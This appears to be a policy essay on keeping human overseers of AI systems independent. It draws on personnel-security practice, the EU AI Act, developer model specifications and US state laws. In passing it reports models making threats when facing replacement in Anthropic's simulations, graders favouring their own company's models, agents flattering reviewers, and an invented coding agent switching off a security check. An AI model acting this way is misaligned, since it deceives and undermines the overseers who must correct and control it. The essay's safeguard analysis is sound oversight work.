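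People don't necessarily inherit these shared errors. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open on a forecasting site both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and detected no influence of the models on human forecasters. But these forecasters were unusually skilled, and the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size Spiro estimated. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), AI help made people's errors less alike. People who diagnosed cancer with an AI tool scored 25.7 on a measure of shared errors, compared with 47.1 for people without it. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.5 to 82.6 per cent with the tool, but only from 67.8 to 70.5 per cent without it.

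The tool probably helped by correcting mistakes that many people make. That is useful in a clinic, but an overseer has to find the AI system's mistakes, which a shared tool is least likely to reveal.

An executive who must decide whether to release a model should not rely on a summary written by that model or a closely related one. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. An independent briefing would give the executive information that had not been filtered by such a model. It could be a page in the tester's own words with the raw results attached, and would take a few hours for each major decision.

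After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack took Israel by surprise again. One failure doesn't prove such units useless, since nobody can count the errors they prevented, but a dissenting assessment helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on it.

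### Declaring a relationship and checking fitness for duty

Americans with security clearances must tell the government about any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, obligation or intimacy. The rule is meant to keep these relationships from being secret. Once the employer knows about one, the employee is much harder to blackmail, and somebody else can take over decisions that affect the foreign national. It is hard to tell how well the rule works, because relationships that people conceal, as Smith did for 17 years, don't appear in the records.

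Before a decision to retire or restrict an AI system, an employer could ask each person involved whether they would rather someone else made it, without requiring a reason. Judges similarly step aside when they know one of the parties, and people don't generally see this as an admission of wrongdoing. This would work only if stepping aside did not harm a person's career, and it would miss anyone who did not recognise their attachment to the system or did not want to give up the decision.

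Nuclear power stations rely less on staff reporting their own problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them to test staff at random for drugs and alcohol, train them to notice signs of impairment in one another, and limit their working hours, for example to 72 in any seven days. These fitness-for-duty rules apply to anyone who can't do the job safely, whatever the cause, so they cover exhausted operators as well as drunk ones.

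A breath test measures a substance known to impair people, but no comparable test exists for emotional dependency on an AI system. Limits on hours are easier to adapt because they apply to everyone and require no diagnosis. They might start with testers who play distressed users all day, since emotional conversations seem to create more reliance than practical ones. Nobody has established the right number of hours.

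### Measures before trust, during trust and underneath both

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) offers a way to organise these safeguards. Paul Martin used to run the British government's agency for protective security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They argue that an AI system, like a person, can be an insider, meaning one that betrays an organisation's trust in potentially harmful ways. They divide personnel security into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, measures taken while it trusts them, and "foundations" such as governance and culture that support both. The table applies this division to AI oversight.

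| Stage | For the overseer | For the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before trust | Vetting, an interview | Evaluation before deployment, checks on training data |
| During trust | A partner, outside review, rotation, a channel for reporting concerns | Limits on access, monitoring, withdrawal if it misbehaves |
| Foundations | Clear responsibility, good management, freedom to disagree | Clear responsibility for each system, plans for incidents |

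The division gives a reason not to expect much from vetting. Martin and Mercer say that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it. An attachment to an AI system would also usually form on the job, after vetting. The division also shows that a company can act on either the AI system or the reviewer. If an agent's output flatters reviewers, changing the agent protects all of them, while counselling protects one reviewer at a time.

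The framework is weakest on how a relationship ends. Martin and Mercer thought in early 2025 that an AI system was unlikely to become hostile just because its owner was about to decommission it, and they listed exit procedures only for humans. Later that year, models facing replacement made threats in Anthropic's simulations. A dependent overseer also has the most to lose when a system is retired, so an exit procedure should leave the decision to retire it to someone who has not worked closely with it.

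Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk from both people and AI "flimsy". They write in a shorter RUSI article, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, that many customary personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them. Their framework can help an employer notice a missing safeguard, but it can't show that the safeguard would work. They also suggest that models from different vendors could check one another, but if the models make the same mistakes, these checks would be less independent than they appear.

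### Rules on the systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the main law written with overseers in mind. Companies must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stop them. The article also mentions automation bias by name. For systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, it generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

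These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the duties would apply from December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 will do little about dependency. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four conditions an effective overseer must meet: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. Article 14 mostly secures the first two, but a dependent overseer could have a working stop button and still not want to press it. The invented reviewer probably gets no protection, because an ordinary coding agent is not usually a high-risk system under the Act.

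The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban has applied since February 2025 and protects everyone, including overseers. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) doubts that it will cover harm that builds up over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. Krook also argues that telling users they are talking to an AI does not stop them from bonding closely with it, and may even deepen their trust. Krook writes mainly about therapy chatbots, but the ban would be just as hard to apply to an agent that a reviewer had worked with for six months, since there might be no single manipulative message.

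Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should not flatter people or encourage reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. If someone depends on it for emotional support, it should help them find other support too. It should not manipulate people, and it should not undermine appropriate human efforts to correct it or shut it down. The last rule protects overseers directly. But the constitution covers only Claude models for general use, and testers cannot assume that a new model follows it, because their job is to find out whether the model behaves as its developer intended.

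OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. An October 2025 version told models to support users' ties with other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. A year later OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care, and kept the models' behaviour subject to human oversight. Like the constitution, it describes the company's aims, and an overseer harmed when a model falls short of them has no obvious right to complain.

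American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. New York requires regular reminders that the companion is not human. Washington passed a law in 2026 that restricts manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, such as simulating distress when they try to leave. The California and New York laws exclude tools that businesses use only for internal work, so a reviewer who spent hours talking with an agent would get no reminder.

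A different Californian law, also in force since January 2026, does protect some overseers. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating when employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents report a catastrophic danger.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What it leaves out for overseers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The public, by equipping overseers of high-risk systems | Willingness to act, and most coding agents |
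| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Everyone | Probably slow influence through harmless-looking messages |
| Claude's constitution | Users and overseers | Models that don't behave as intended |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Users and, through its rules on human oversight, overseers | Any right to enforce it |
| State laws on companion chatbots | Consumers, especially minors | AI tools for internal work |
| California's law on advanced models | Staff who manage catastrophic risk | Smaller faults and most employers |

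### Privacy and honest dissent

Some safeguards would let an employer look into workers' private lives. Workers sometimes turn to AI for emotional support, so checking the logs for signs of attachment would also reveal divorces, illnesses and complaints about the boss. Staff who knew about the checks might move those conversations to their own phones, where they could leak company secrets without the employer knowing. Others might have nobody else to confide in, so monitoring could make them more isolated. Since most alarms would probably be false, the people harmed would mostly be doing their jobs well.

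Calling a reviewer "influenced" can also do harm, because the reviewer can hardly disprove it. Suppose the reviewer argues against retiring the agent because its replacement is worse at spotting fraud, and a manager answers that the reviewer has grown too fond of the agent. A dependent reviewer would be expected to deny this too, and anything the reviewer has learned from working with the agent now looks like a product of its influence. Colleagues who see this happen will keep their own doubts to themselves.

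Managers are also likely to suspect the wrong people. They are much more likely to question the state of mind of a reviewer who delays a launch or speaks up for the system's interests, as Lemoine said happened to him at Google, than that of a reviewer who is fond of the agent and approves every release on time. The second reviewer causes managers no trouble but may be letting faults through. Families who treated a movement's converts as brainwashed made a similar mistake, and sometimes drove them further into it.

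One reply is to judge the argument on its merits, since a reviewer who adores the agent may still be right about the fraud. The company could give the claim and the evidence to an engineer who doesn't know who raised it, and have that engineer compare the two agents on past cases. This works well for factual disputes, but less well when the only evidence is the reviewer's impression that the agent is careful. In that case, a possible attachment is a fair reason to ask for a second opinion. Blind review also can't settle whether a chatbot has interests of its own, but a company that faces that question can at least answer the argument in writing, without discussing the health of the person who made it.

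An independent appeal would deal with cases in which the employer wants to act against the overseer. Under American nuclear rules, a worker who the plant believes has broken its fitness-for-duty policy can see the grounds, respond and have someone outside the programme review the decision. An AI developer could promise the same before it removed anyone from a job for being under a system's influence. Appeals are slow, so the company might need to hand an urgent decision to someone else in the meantime, but it could do that without changing the person's pay or position.

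Overseers also need a way to report problems without going through the manager who doubts them. California protects staff at advanced AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, but most faults are smaller. The reviewer's disabled security check would probably not qualify. An employer can fill this gap with a channel that accepts any concern about a system, including one that managers think is misguided.

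These replies don't make it acceptable to search private conversations for signs of affection. The AI Act bans most uses of AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, but the ban doesn't cover typed messages, where attachment to an agent would be most likely to show, so employers would have to rule out such searches themselves.

The objection has much less force against a second reader or a sample of old approvals, because those measures examine the work and apply to everyone, without accusing anyone. Somebody ought to read the company's records of what an agent did on a payment system, but not an employee's conversation with it about a divorce, even if both took place in the same window. An employer could therefore give staff a separate assistant for personal use and promise not to read those conversations.

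### Redesigning the reviewer's job

The invented reviewer originally worked alone and had to read everything the agent wrote. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that this would be unpleasant as well as risky. Its participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers. Many tried to check every one, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted contact with other overseers and a clear account of their responsibilities.

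Suppose the agent produces 100 changes a month and each takes 15 minutes to read, so the reviewer spends 25 hours on them. Twenty of the changes affect payments or security. An engineer from another team now reads those 20 as well, and both people record a verdict before they compare notes or read the agent's explanation. An outsider rereads ten of the other 80, chosen at random. This adds seven and a half hours of reading a month, an increase of 30 per cent.

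The reviewer serves for two years, and the engineer's term is staggered so that they never leave together. Nobody has shown that two years is the right length, but it is long enough to learn the code and well short of 18 years. Each newcomer reviews some old approvals before meeting the person they will replace. When the reviewer changes, the agent keeps its technical notes but loses its record of conversations with the previous reviewer. Any AI system that helps the reviewer with checking comes from another developer, and its agreement does not count as a second opinion.

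The reviewer and the engineer receive alerts directly from the security log, without the agent summarising them first. Either can suspend the agent's access to the payment system. Neither decides whether to retire the agent, but both can give evidence and can appeal if someone dismisses what they say as a sign of attachment to the agent.

When the agent switches off the security check, the reviewer and the engineer therefore both get the alert. The reviewer might still want to give the agent the benefit of the doubt, perhaps with good reason. But the engineer can restore the check that afternoon, and they can argue about the agent afterwards.
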